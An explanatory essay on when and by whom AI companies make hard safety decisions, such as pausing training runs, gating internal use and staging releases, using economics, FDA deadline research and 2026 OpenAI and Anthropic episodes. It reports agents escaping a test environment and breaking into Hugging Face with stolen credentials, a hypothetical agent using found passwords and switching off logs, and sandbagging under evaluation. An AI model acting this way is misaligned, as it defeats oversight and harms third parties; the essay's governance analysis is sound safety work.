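# When and by whom hard safety decisions are made in AI companies: designing timing, authority and incentives

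## What a hard safety decision is and who holds the right to make it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, sometimes have to choose between reducing a risk and keeping to a schedule. They may delay a training run, restrict a model to part of their own staff, or hold back a release. Such a choice is a hard safety decision when the precaution has a large and certain downside but informed people still disagree about the risk. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies were judging different models, so both may have been right.

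In a hypothetical case, a company will launch a new model in two weeks. The model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, running code and using other software for hours at a time. A tester gives it 1,000 such tasks, and in 20 of them it does something nobody authorised, such as using a password it found in a file or switching off a log. If customers run 50,000 long tasks a day, the same 2% rate would mean unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks a day, most of them probably trivial. The sales team has already announced the launch date. Can the tester stop the launch? If she can't, who can, and on what evidence? What happens to her if the launch slips by a month and the fault turns out to be harmless?

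The last question has a recent and disputed parallel in OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, which the company confirmed in October 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while one of them, Mikita Balesni, said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that two of the three had helped investigate a serious break-in by OpenAI's own agents. The dispute was about contact with outside researchers rather than a blocked launch, and the public statements do not settle who is right. But the three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues more afraid to speak, which can happen whichever account is true.

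### The stages of a model's life

A model passes through roughly five stages on its way to the public, each with a different safety decision. The stages overlap because a company sells one version while it trains the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process more broadly into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. This takes weeks or months on a very large number of chips. The safety decision is whether to start, and how large a model to attempt, before there is a finished model to test. Anthropic postponed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic said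 it had decided this independently of any safety incident, so the episode is evidence that a developer will accept a delay of that length, but not that a finding of danger can cause one.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Models now run code and use tools during this training, so they can cause harm long before release. The company has to decide whether to continue a run and how tightly to isolate it. OpenAI faced this decision in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks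 on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

Once a model is useful, staff start working with it, often with access to the company's own code and computers. This is the first stage at which a model can overstep its instructions and do harm, so the company has to decide who may use it and with what permissions. OpenAI placed a "blocking" alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before internal use of Astra, the model at the centre of that summer's delays. This is an example of a gate, a set point in development that a model may not pass without a recorded decision. The law has begun to cover this stage too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers some internal deployments where the danger is that a model gets round human oversight.

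In a limited release, the company chooses which customers get access and which capabilities they can use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and to make the rest of the model available more widely.

General release opens the model to anyone with an account. The company decides whether to release the model at all and with which safeguards, and this decision is the hardest to reverse. Withdrawing a model from the company's own servers is possible but breaks customers' products, and a model can't be recalled once the company has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

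The hypothetical case falls at this last stage, which is late. If staff had already been running long tasks on the model for a month, someone could have counted the unauthorised actions during that time.

### Four steps in one decision

"Who decides?" is too coarse a question for the tester's problem. A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, veto, carry out or check a decision, and different people can hold these powers. The standard account comes from two economists, Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, who divide a decision into four steps:

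- initiation, the making of proposals;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the carrying out;
- monitoring, the measurement of how well the people involved performed, and the rewards that follow.

Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They claim that organisations whose managers do not own most of the business survive in part by separating management from control. A manager who proposes a project, approves it and then evaluates the results can serve himself at the owners' expense. One person may still manage some decisions and control others, provided that nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision. In a small firm, where one or two people have the relevant knowledge and also own the company, they think it efficient to let those people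 both manage and control decisions.

In the invented case the tester can initiate. She writes up the 20 incidents and proposes a month's delay.

Someone else ratifies the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. The company's leadership may accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. This keeps ratification separate from the testers and the product team, but the separation is weaker at the top, because the executives who ratify a delay also answer for revenue and launch dates. They may also depend heavily on whoever summarises the evidence, which is why economists distinguish formal authority, the official right to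 decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

Engineers then have to keep the model off the servers, and sales staff have to tell the customers. An approved delay can still fail at this stage if, for instance, a large client has a trial version and nobody switches it off.

Monitoring means checking later whether the delay happened and whether the repair worked. Fama and Jensen count rewards under this step, so the episode's effect on the tester's pay and prospects is also part of the decision process, even though no organisation chart would show it. Outsiders can do some of the checking. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who will work on its models with access to some internal resources. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the step but objected that none of the four will check whether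 OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices.

The theory needs some care when applied to dangerous decisions rather than business ones. Fama and Jensen want to protect the people who bear the financial risk, usually shareholders. If an AI model causes serious harm, much of the loss falls on people who own no shares, so a board that ratifies decisions faithfully on the shareholders' behalf might still approve the launch. Fama and Jensen also argue that the forms of organisation that survive are those that deliver what customers want at the lowest price, but this does not imply that those forms are safe. Their vocabulary still applies to dangerous decisions, as does their warning about people who approve their own proposals.

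It also matters a great deal whether the launch or the delay needs approval. If the launch goes ahead unless somebody approves a delay, the tester has two weeks to find a senior ally. If the launch itself needs approval at a gate, the product team has to find the ally, and the launch waits until someone approves it. OpenAI has adopted the cautious default for one narrow class of event. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

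### Evidence and backing

How a hard safety decision turns out depends mostly on evidence and backing. Evidence is how far the available facts would persuade a competent sceptic. Backing is the support from executives, the board, staff, investors or the law that lets a decision stand once made.

The 2% figure can rest on very different amounts of evidence. With 20 incidents in 1,000 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. One incident in 50 tasks is also 2%, but the interval runs from under 0.5% to over 10%. Both calculations assume that the test tasks resemble what customers will do, and people in a real meeting would probably dispute that assumption first.

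Backing can be strong or weak regardless of this. The two examples of strong backing below are real. Both concern OpenAI's Astra model, whose release the company slowed on 7 August because of the model's cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The two examples of weak backing are invented.

| | Strong backing | Weak backing |
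|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | By 1 September OpenAI had concluded from its tests that Astra met its "Critical" cyber threshold. It had delayed parts of the development and release, and it limited access to the most advanced functions (OpenAI). | The tester has 20 logged incidents in 1,000 tasks. The chief executive has promised investors the date, and the launch goes ahead. |
| **Weak evidence** | In early August OpenAI had only preliminary signs that Astra might reach the threshold. It slowed the model anyway (Axios). | An engineer notices two odd transcripts and mentions them in a meeting. Nobody senior takes the matter up. |

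The real cases sit in one column because companies announce their pauses, whereas an objection that failed usually leaves no public trace unless somebody leaks it or resigns. Anyone who judges AI companies by their announced decisions will overestimate how often the companies act on evidence.

Astra is also a less clear example of acting on weak evidence than it appears in the table. OpenAI attributed its new urgency that August to both the preliminary findings about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. Although Astra had no part in the break-in, everyone in the company knew it had happened, which must have made it easier to defend a burdensome precaution against a model whose danger was still uncertain. The tester in the invented case has no such incident to point to.

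### Frameworks, safety cases and risk reports

Developers use a few kinds of document to convey evidence to people who did not run the tests. One is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Both counts include Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its commitment to pause training. A framework helps only if it covers the problem. The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, so a model below all of them could take unauthorised actions in 2% of long tasks without triggering any duty under the framework. If the same model counted as "High"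 in cyber capability, OpenAI would have to put safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in place before large-scale internal use.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that the developer argue that the probability of catastrophe during a set period is below a threshold, for example 0.1%, and that a separate evaluator assess the argument. They also propose that independent experts write the opposing case, because an evaluator may not notice what the developer left out. In the invented case, the company could hardly argue that its model is trustworthy, so it would have to argue that its monitoring catches the unauthorised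 actions before they do serious damage, which somebody can test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as still an aspiration, though the company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement run continues.

A risk report gives the current level of risk and does not have to show that the system meets a standard. The tester could write one this afternoon, listing the 20 incidents, the interval around the rate, and the worst thing the model did. To write a safety case from the same facts, she would first have to convince herself that a 2% rate is acceptable.

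### Evidence comes late, and so does the pressure

Evidence about a model usually improves with time. Before pretraining, a developer has forecasts. During reinforcement learning, it can test saved copies of the model. Internal use adds records of real work, and after release, users give the model far more tasks than testers could run. The wording on Astra changed from "may meet" the Critical threshold in August to "meets" on 1 September, after several more weeks of evaluation. But the evidence may not improve if a model is "sandbagging", which OpenAI's framework describes as performing differently under evaluation than in real conditions. Repeating the same tests on such a model mostly adds false confidence.

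A developer loses more by stopping later in development. Before training begins, it has chips to reassign, but by the time it is about to launch, it has customers, announced dates and a year's spending to recover. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". InfoCom reported that OpenAI later complained of having to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives more people a reason to mind a missed date.

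Waiting for better evidence also carries a safety risk, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Six months before launch, the month's delay the tester wants would have cost the company very little, but she would have had only a forecast to support her request. She now has 20 recorded incidents, but the launch is two weeks away.

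## Choosing when to decide

The tester is in a bad position because the company fixed the launch date before it fixed the date of the safety decision. The company can reverse that order by listing the decisions a model will need, from the start of pretraining to general release. For each decision, it then estimates what it will know at that point, what more it would learn by waiting, what it would lose by waiting, and what it could still undo if it went ahead and was wrong. The list for the model in the invented case might look like this.

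| Decision | What the company knows | What a wait would add | What the wait costs | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining | Forecasts, and the record of the previous model | Results from small trial runs, better security | Some weeks of lead, chips to reassign | Nearly everything, since no model exists |
| Continue reinforcement learning | Tests of saved copies | Tests of later copies, repairs to the isolation | Idle chips, later stages slip | The run itself, but no damage an agent has done outside |
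| Let staff use the model | Tests of the finished model | Records from a few closely watched users | Staff work with an older model | Access, but not the code the model has already written |
| Release to chosen customers | Records of internal work | More records of internal work | Some revenue | Access, at the price of annoying a few customers |
| Release to everyone | Records from the chosen customers | Rarer faults, time for others to prepare | Revenue and promised dates | Access at a high price, and nothing at all for published weights |

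Some steps are harder to undo than they look. A model that staff have used for a month may have graded another model's work or written training data for it, and those effects remain after the first model is switched off. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model so that they can remove its effects.

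The decision belongs just before the first step that the company can't easily undo. An announcement is hard to undo, so the test that informs the decision has to start early enough to finish before anyone outside the company is told a release date. In the tester's company, a month of monitored internal use would come first, then the decision, then the announcement. The sales team would dislike this because it would have to sell the product without a release date for that month.

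### Why an irreversible step should wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) used land development to make an economic case for delaying irreversible decisions. They considered an authority that can develop wild land now or leave it and decide later. If the authority builds and then learns that people valued the wilderness more than it thought, it can't restore the land, but if it waits and learns that they valued it less, it can still build. Arrow and Fisher showed that the authority should count this loss of flexibility as a cost of building now, even if it isn't particularly averse to risk. A project whose expected benefits narrowly exceed its ordinary costs may therefore be worth postponing.

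Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the idea to firms in *Investment under Uncertainty*. In their example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 this year, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building the factory today earns an average profit of $600 in today's money. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises can expect about $773. Waiting is worth more because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price falls.

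This works only if somebody learns something during the wait that could change the decision. Writing as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. He thought the extra time worthwhile only if companies used it to strengthen their safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

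Waiting also makes sense only if the opportunity will still be there afterwards. A rival may take the market in the meantime, and Dixit and Pindyck accept that this can justify moving early. AI companies make a similar argument about their technical lead, which is hard to win back. Waiting and releasing can therefore both cause irreversible losses, but the losses are very unequal, because a company that falls six weeks behind can still release its model but can't take back dangerous weights once it has published them.

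### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 40 if it is safe and −600 if it is unsafe, and that the chance of "unsafe" is 5%. The unit could be millions of dollars, with harm to outsiders included. Releasing now is worth

0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 600 = 8.

Without more information, the company should release the model. But suppose it can run a test that fails 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and will release the model only if it passes.

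- A safe model passes in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases, which contributes 0.855 × 40 = 34.2.
- An unsafe model passes in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of cases, which contributes 0.01 × −600 = −6.
- In the remaining 13.5% of cases the model fails, stays unreleased and contributes nothing.

The total is 28.2 before subtracting the cost of the test. That is 20.2 more than the value of releasing now, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 20.2, including the cost of delay.

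About 13.5% of models fail this test, and about 70% of those (9.5% of all models) are safe. Holding back models that fail is still right, because a 30% chance of losing 600 far outweighs a 70% chance of gaining 40. But a company that judges its testers by how many of the stopped launches were dangerous will decide after a few rounds that they raise too many false alarms.

The 5% is a guess, and people in a real meeting would spend most of their time arguing about it. A colleague who puts the chance at 10% thinks that releasing now is worth −24, so without a test she would not release at all. For her the test raises the value from 0 to 20.4, almost exactly the gain expected by someone who puts the chance at 5%. They disagree about whether to launch today but can agree that the test is worth about 20. However, someone who puts the chance at 1% expects the test to add only 0.8 and will think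 it a waste of a month.

The cost of the test depends on when the company runs it. Suppose the test takes a month and uses 2 units of staff time and computing. Six months before launch, it can run alongside other work without delaying anything, so it costs only those 2 units, and the company gains 18.2 compared with launching untested. Two weeks before an announced launch, the same test on the same model means breaking promises to customers and explaining the delay to investors, which might cost another 25. The total of 27 is above the limit. Testing first is now worth 28.2 − 27 = 1.2, compared with 8 for launching untested. A manager who launches untested at that point has done the sum correctly, and the company made its mistake earlier, when it promised the date.

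A fallback can remove much of the extra 25, because a bad test result then need not move the launch date. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its safety testers knew they would have little time. An OpenAI representative told The Washington Post (July 2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal) that he and the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version, which his team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team also rehearsed in the weeks beforehand so that testing could begin as soon as the model was ready. A fallback doesn't lengthen the test, though, and some faults appear only after long use.

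The example counts the whole loss of 600. A company that expects to bear only 200 of it, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, will value an immediate release at 28 and the test at 4.2. It would refuse to pay 5 for the test, even though the test is worth 20.2 when everyone's losses are included.

### What deadlines do to judgement

The calculation also assumes that people judge the evidence equally well when a deadline is near, but research on drug approvals suggests they may not.

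In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug companies in exchange for accepting target dates for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined when the FDA approved every new molecular entity (roughly, a drug with a new active ingredient) from 1950 to 2005. Once the target dates applied, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them.

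For drugs submitted from January 1993 onwards, the three researchers compared approvals in the last two months before the deadline with approvals at all other times. They reported the differences as odds ratios, where 1 would mean no difference:

- 5.5 for later withdrawal on safety grounds (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8);
- 4.4 for a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label (1.2 to 20.5);
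- 3.3 for the manufacturer's dropping at least one form of the drug (1.5 to 7.5).

The intervals are wide because companies withdraw few drugs. FDA staff also challenged the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter and his colleagues published corrected figures in reply. The ratios above predate that correction, so they are not reliable estimates of the effect's size. The direction of the effect has held up better. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012) again found more withdrawals and severe safety warnings among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines.

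The pattern could also arise without haste, because difficult drugs take longer to review and so might pile up near any deadline and cause more trouble later. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by examining dates that have little to do with how difficult a drug is. It finds that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that the drugs approved then have more adverse effects. This makes haste a more likely cause, but doesn't prove that it explains the pattern at the FDA's formal deadlines.

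Drug approvals bunched near the FDA's review deadlines, even though the deadlines did not favour approval. If the date passed without a decision, the drug stayed off the market, and the agency could also meet its target by turning the application down. A gate that blocks a launch by default can therefore still put its reviewers under pressure if everyone knows when they have to finish. The pressure is probably worse in an AI company, where the reviewers and the people waiting for their answer have the same employer.

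Removing the deadline isn't obviously better. Congress wanted target dates because sick people were waiting for slow reviews, and a safety review with no end date lets reviewers block a launch indefinitely without having to justify it. A company can instead fix when the test starts and how long it runs, and wait for the result before setting a launch date.

### Gates before training

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both moved some gates much earlier, to points where they have made fewer promises to outsiders. The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already proposed that developers make a safety case for developing a system as well as for deploying it, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But permission to continue training seldom depended on the results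 of those evaluations. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a "Critical" one needed them during development too.

The safety documentation OpenAI has wanted since September 2026 goes further, because a frontier reinforcement learning run could not continue without it. The guidelines apply only to this kind of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key* points out, so internal use and release need their own gates. OpenAI described those gates in November. A model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to customers.

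The weakness of early gates is that the company has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can't, for example, count the model's unauthorised actions. OpenAI therefore bases the early decision less on the model's character and more on its surroundings. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment, and it now thinks responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

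A company can test the isolation of its training environment in advance. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But the model in training may become stronger than the models used in the test, so the argument that isolation will hold still depends partly on a forecast. The September guidelines would reduce this dependence by having developers repeat the test with saved copies of the model from the training run, after a safety analysis.

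Smaller runs are another source of early evidence. While its largest planned run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI trained and evaluated at a smaller scale to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is close to what Arrow and Fisher had in mind, since the company postponed the costly step and used the time to learn about it. But some behaviour appears only at the larger scale.

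OpenAI has also proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one shared measure for deciding when developers must show better monitoring. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would use it alongside other evaluations. Developers can track perplexity during pretraining, so it suits an early decision point. But it indicates how capable a model is becoming, not whether it is safe.

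OpenAI's word "continuing" suggests a partial solution. A company can approve training only up to the next saved copy of the model, test that copy, and then decide again, instead of approving the whole run based on a forecast. Each approval then commits the company to less, and every approval after the first is based on test results.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic put its decision point before pretraining, which it postponed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) listed the delay among the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November that also outlined a possible law. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

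Anthropic delayed its next model to January to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It was also assessing significant new algorithms before using them in training, both for safety and for how easily people can monitor the resulting models. This check comes even earlier than the delay, and acting on it may be relatively easy. A training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow is much easier to reject while it is a research result than after the company has built its main product on it.

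The delay doesn't fit the worked example perfectly, because Anthropic used it mostly to add protection rather than to gather information. In the same calculation, each percentage point taken off the chance of "unsafe" is worth 6.4, so six weeks of real repairs could justify the delay even if nobody learned anything new. But a delay for repairs should last until the repairs are good enough, and somebody has to judge when that is.

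The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining began, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is ready. The post did accept that something had been delayed. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

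The complaint about dates is easier to answer, because an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, could confirm them in an afternoon. The complaint about readiness is more serious, because it would stand even if every date were public. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* notes that the delay could be extended and that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. If Anthropic hasn't settled what would count as "ready", it has set a later starting date but not yet much of a condition for starting.

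thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raised a similar doubt about a larger promise. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The commentator saw no explanation of how Amodei would find this out, or of why he expected that he would then stop.

### Fourteen days before a model helps to build the next

The essay also announced that Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The concern behind the wait is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human participation. Amodei proposed that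 the law set a starting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified public agency could extend. He also wanted companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, instead of only at launch.

The placement makes sense because this is one of the less reversible steps in the table. Once a model has helped design its successor, its mistakes may be built into a system that nobody can easily take apart. The step also comes before any customer has been given a date. The exemption is useful too, because two weeks of safety research produce records of real work.

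The exemption is also the weakest part of the rule. Tech Trenches pointed out that it depends on the distinction between capability research and safety research, and that Anthropic draws this distinction itself. Much work is both. For example, a better way of catching a model's coding errors makes the model safer and a better product. And because staff may use the model for safety work from the first day, the rule doesn't delay when it starts running tasks inside the company.

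Others objected that the wait was too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate and considered a future in which six more generations of models lead to a far more dangerous system. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, which would slow the whole field very little.

Whether 14 days is too short for a gate depends on what the company needs to find out. If a fault occurs on average once in every N tasks, a tester has to run about 3N tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that occurs in 2% of tasks therefore takes about 150 tasks, which can be run in a morning. One that occurs in 1 task out of 10,000 takes about 30,000, or more than 2,100 a day for two weeks. A company with a great deal of computing power could run that many, but a model that behaves well because it recognises the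 test could pass them all. Setting a fixed number of days therefore isn't enough, because the company also has to run enough of the right tasks in that time.

### Releasing to a few people first

By the time a company is ready to release a model, it has usually learned most of what it can from its own staff. It doesn't know how people outside the company will use the model, and it can't find that out by waiting. A limited release lets it learn this while most of the release decision is still open.

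If the tester's company let in customers who account for 1% of the expected 50,000 long tasks a day, it would see 500 tasks and about 10 unauthorised actions a day, few enough for people to read every one. In 60 days it would collect 30,000 tasks, which would give it a good chance of catching the one-in-10,000 fault. Unlike an ordinary test, this would also earn some money.

The best-known example from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations, mainly for defensive security work, rather than releasing it to the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later treated the model as the case that showed AI's cyber risks were real. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which he said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up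 "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

What Anthropic gains from restricting access depends on whom it lets in. Security teams can show how well the model finds flaws, and they can repair their own systems before attackers have anything similar. Those repairs reduce the harm from a later general release even if Anthropic learns nothing. But defenders who have signed an agreement don't behave like criminals, so months of good conduct among them are weak evidence about misuse by the public. To learn about public misuse, Anthropic has to hire people to attack its safeguards, or widen access in steps and monitor each step. Anthropic seems to treat misuse as a separate question, since Tech Trenches reports that it is also holding some newer models back from general release until its filters for detecting harmful requests improve.

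A limited release also relies on the assumption that a few users can do only a little harm. That is roughly true of the tester's model, because most of its unauthorised actions are trivial and each affects one customer. It is much less true of a model that can break into computers, because a single user with stolen access could do a large share of the damage. For a model like that, the company should put its main gate before the limited release and keep the first group small enough to know each member by name.

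Finally, the company has to be able to refuse a wider release after the limited one. If it has already announced a date for everyone else to get access, it has set the same deadline as before, and the tester will again be asking for a month when she has two weeks.

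## Writing down in advance what evidence will trigger action

Testing early produces a result in time to act on it, but the company still has to decide what result should stop the launch. If nobody has agreed on that, 20 unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks will look alarming to the tester and acceptable to the head of sales, and both may be sincere. A company can avoid part of this argument by writing a trigger, which is evidence specified in advance that obliges the company to act or decide. A crude example is "We will not release an agent that takes unauthorised actions in more than 2.5% of long tasks."

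### Why a company might tie its own hands

A decision can be better if it is made in advance, even though a manager who decides on the day knows more. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why, and one of its examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it can announce that it will never pay for dams. But once people have built the houses, dams are better than a disaster, so a sensible government pays for them. People who foresee this go ahead and build. The government's goals are the same, but its best choice has changed because people acted on what they expected it to do. Economists call its plan never to pay for dams time-inconsistent, because the plan is best when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

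An AI launch can go the same way. A year ahead, nearly everyone in the tester's company might agree not to release an agent that oversteps its instructions in one task out of 50. Two weeks ahead, with a date promised to customers, many of the same people would release it. Much of the benefit of a credible rule comes before anyone has to apply it, because the rule changes what people promise. The sales team probably promised that date because it expected management to give way. If it had believed the company would hold back a failing model, it would have promised less, and the delay would have cost the company less.

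People also tend to give a burden more weight when it is about to fall on them, so a manager who calmly accepts a hypothetical delay in January may find the real one intolerable in June. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on this tendency.

The people who write a rule know less than the people who later have to follow it. Kydland and Prescott thought rules were still worth having in economic policy, and they suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change a rule to avoid a consequence they already saw coming. Two years is far too long for AI, but a company could make any change to a trigger apply only from the next model onwards.

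### If this capability, then this safeguard

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed a standard form for such rules in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023). A developer names a dangerous capability, a test that would give early warning of it, the safeguards that would contain it, and what the developer will do if the capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

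METR's main example is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would not deploy the model, even internally, unless it could prevent anyone, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough to stop thieves from taking the model's weights. Until it had that security, it would protect the weights as well as it could and develop no more models with that capability.

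This form is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can agree on the rule. Someone who thinks AI will never be much help with weapons expects the rule never to restrict anything, while someone who is worried expects it to do so soon. METR made this argument, on the condition that the tests are accurate. But the agreement may not last past the first positive result, because a manager who signed expecting never to see one has a strong reason to blame the test.

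Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, after taking METR's advice. Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, which Anthropic defined as 50% success on a list of tasks. An ability counted even if testers had to bring it out with extra training, as long as that training cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic promised to have the ASL-3 security measures ready before training such a model, and the deployment measures before anyone used it.

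Because nobody can test a model continuously, Anthropic built in a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power it would take to train an equally good model without improved methods). It aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one test would then be at about four sixths of the dangerous level by the next, so training could stop in time. Anthropic would also test every three months, in case better tools or fine-tuning had made an existing model stronger.

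If the alarm sounded and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, publish the change, and resume training. Every trigger needs a way to correct a bad test, but the company will be looking for faults in the test when it most wants to find them, because finding one could let it resume training.

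### The parts of a usable trigger

The table lists seven things a trigger has to specify. The middle column shows how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dealt with each one for weapons, and the last column gives a version for the tester's company.

| Part | Anthropic, May 2025 | The tester's company |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Help that the model gives to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 long tasks |
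| Threshold | "Significantly" more help than the internet gave in 2023 | 25 |
| Who measures | Anthropic's staff, with outside findings where available | Testers who don't report to the head of the product |
| How often | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | At each major saved copy, and before anyone announces a date |
| "Cannot rule out" | Anthropic can't show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold | The 95% interval reaches above 25 |
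| Default if unclear | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold | No release; run more tasks |
| Who may change the rule | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting an outside trust; the public sees the change before it takes effect | The board, in public, from the next model onwards |

The company should have a reason for setting the threshold at 25 incidents per 1,000 long tasks. For example, if customers run 50,000 long tasks a day, that rate produces 1,250 incidents a day, which could be the most the company's monitoring staff can handle. Counting incidents also gives minor and serious ones equal weight, so the company might add a second trigger for any single case in which the model switches off a log.

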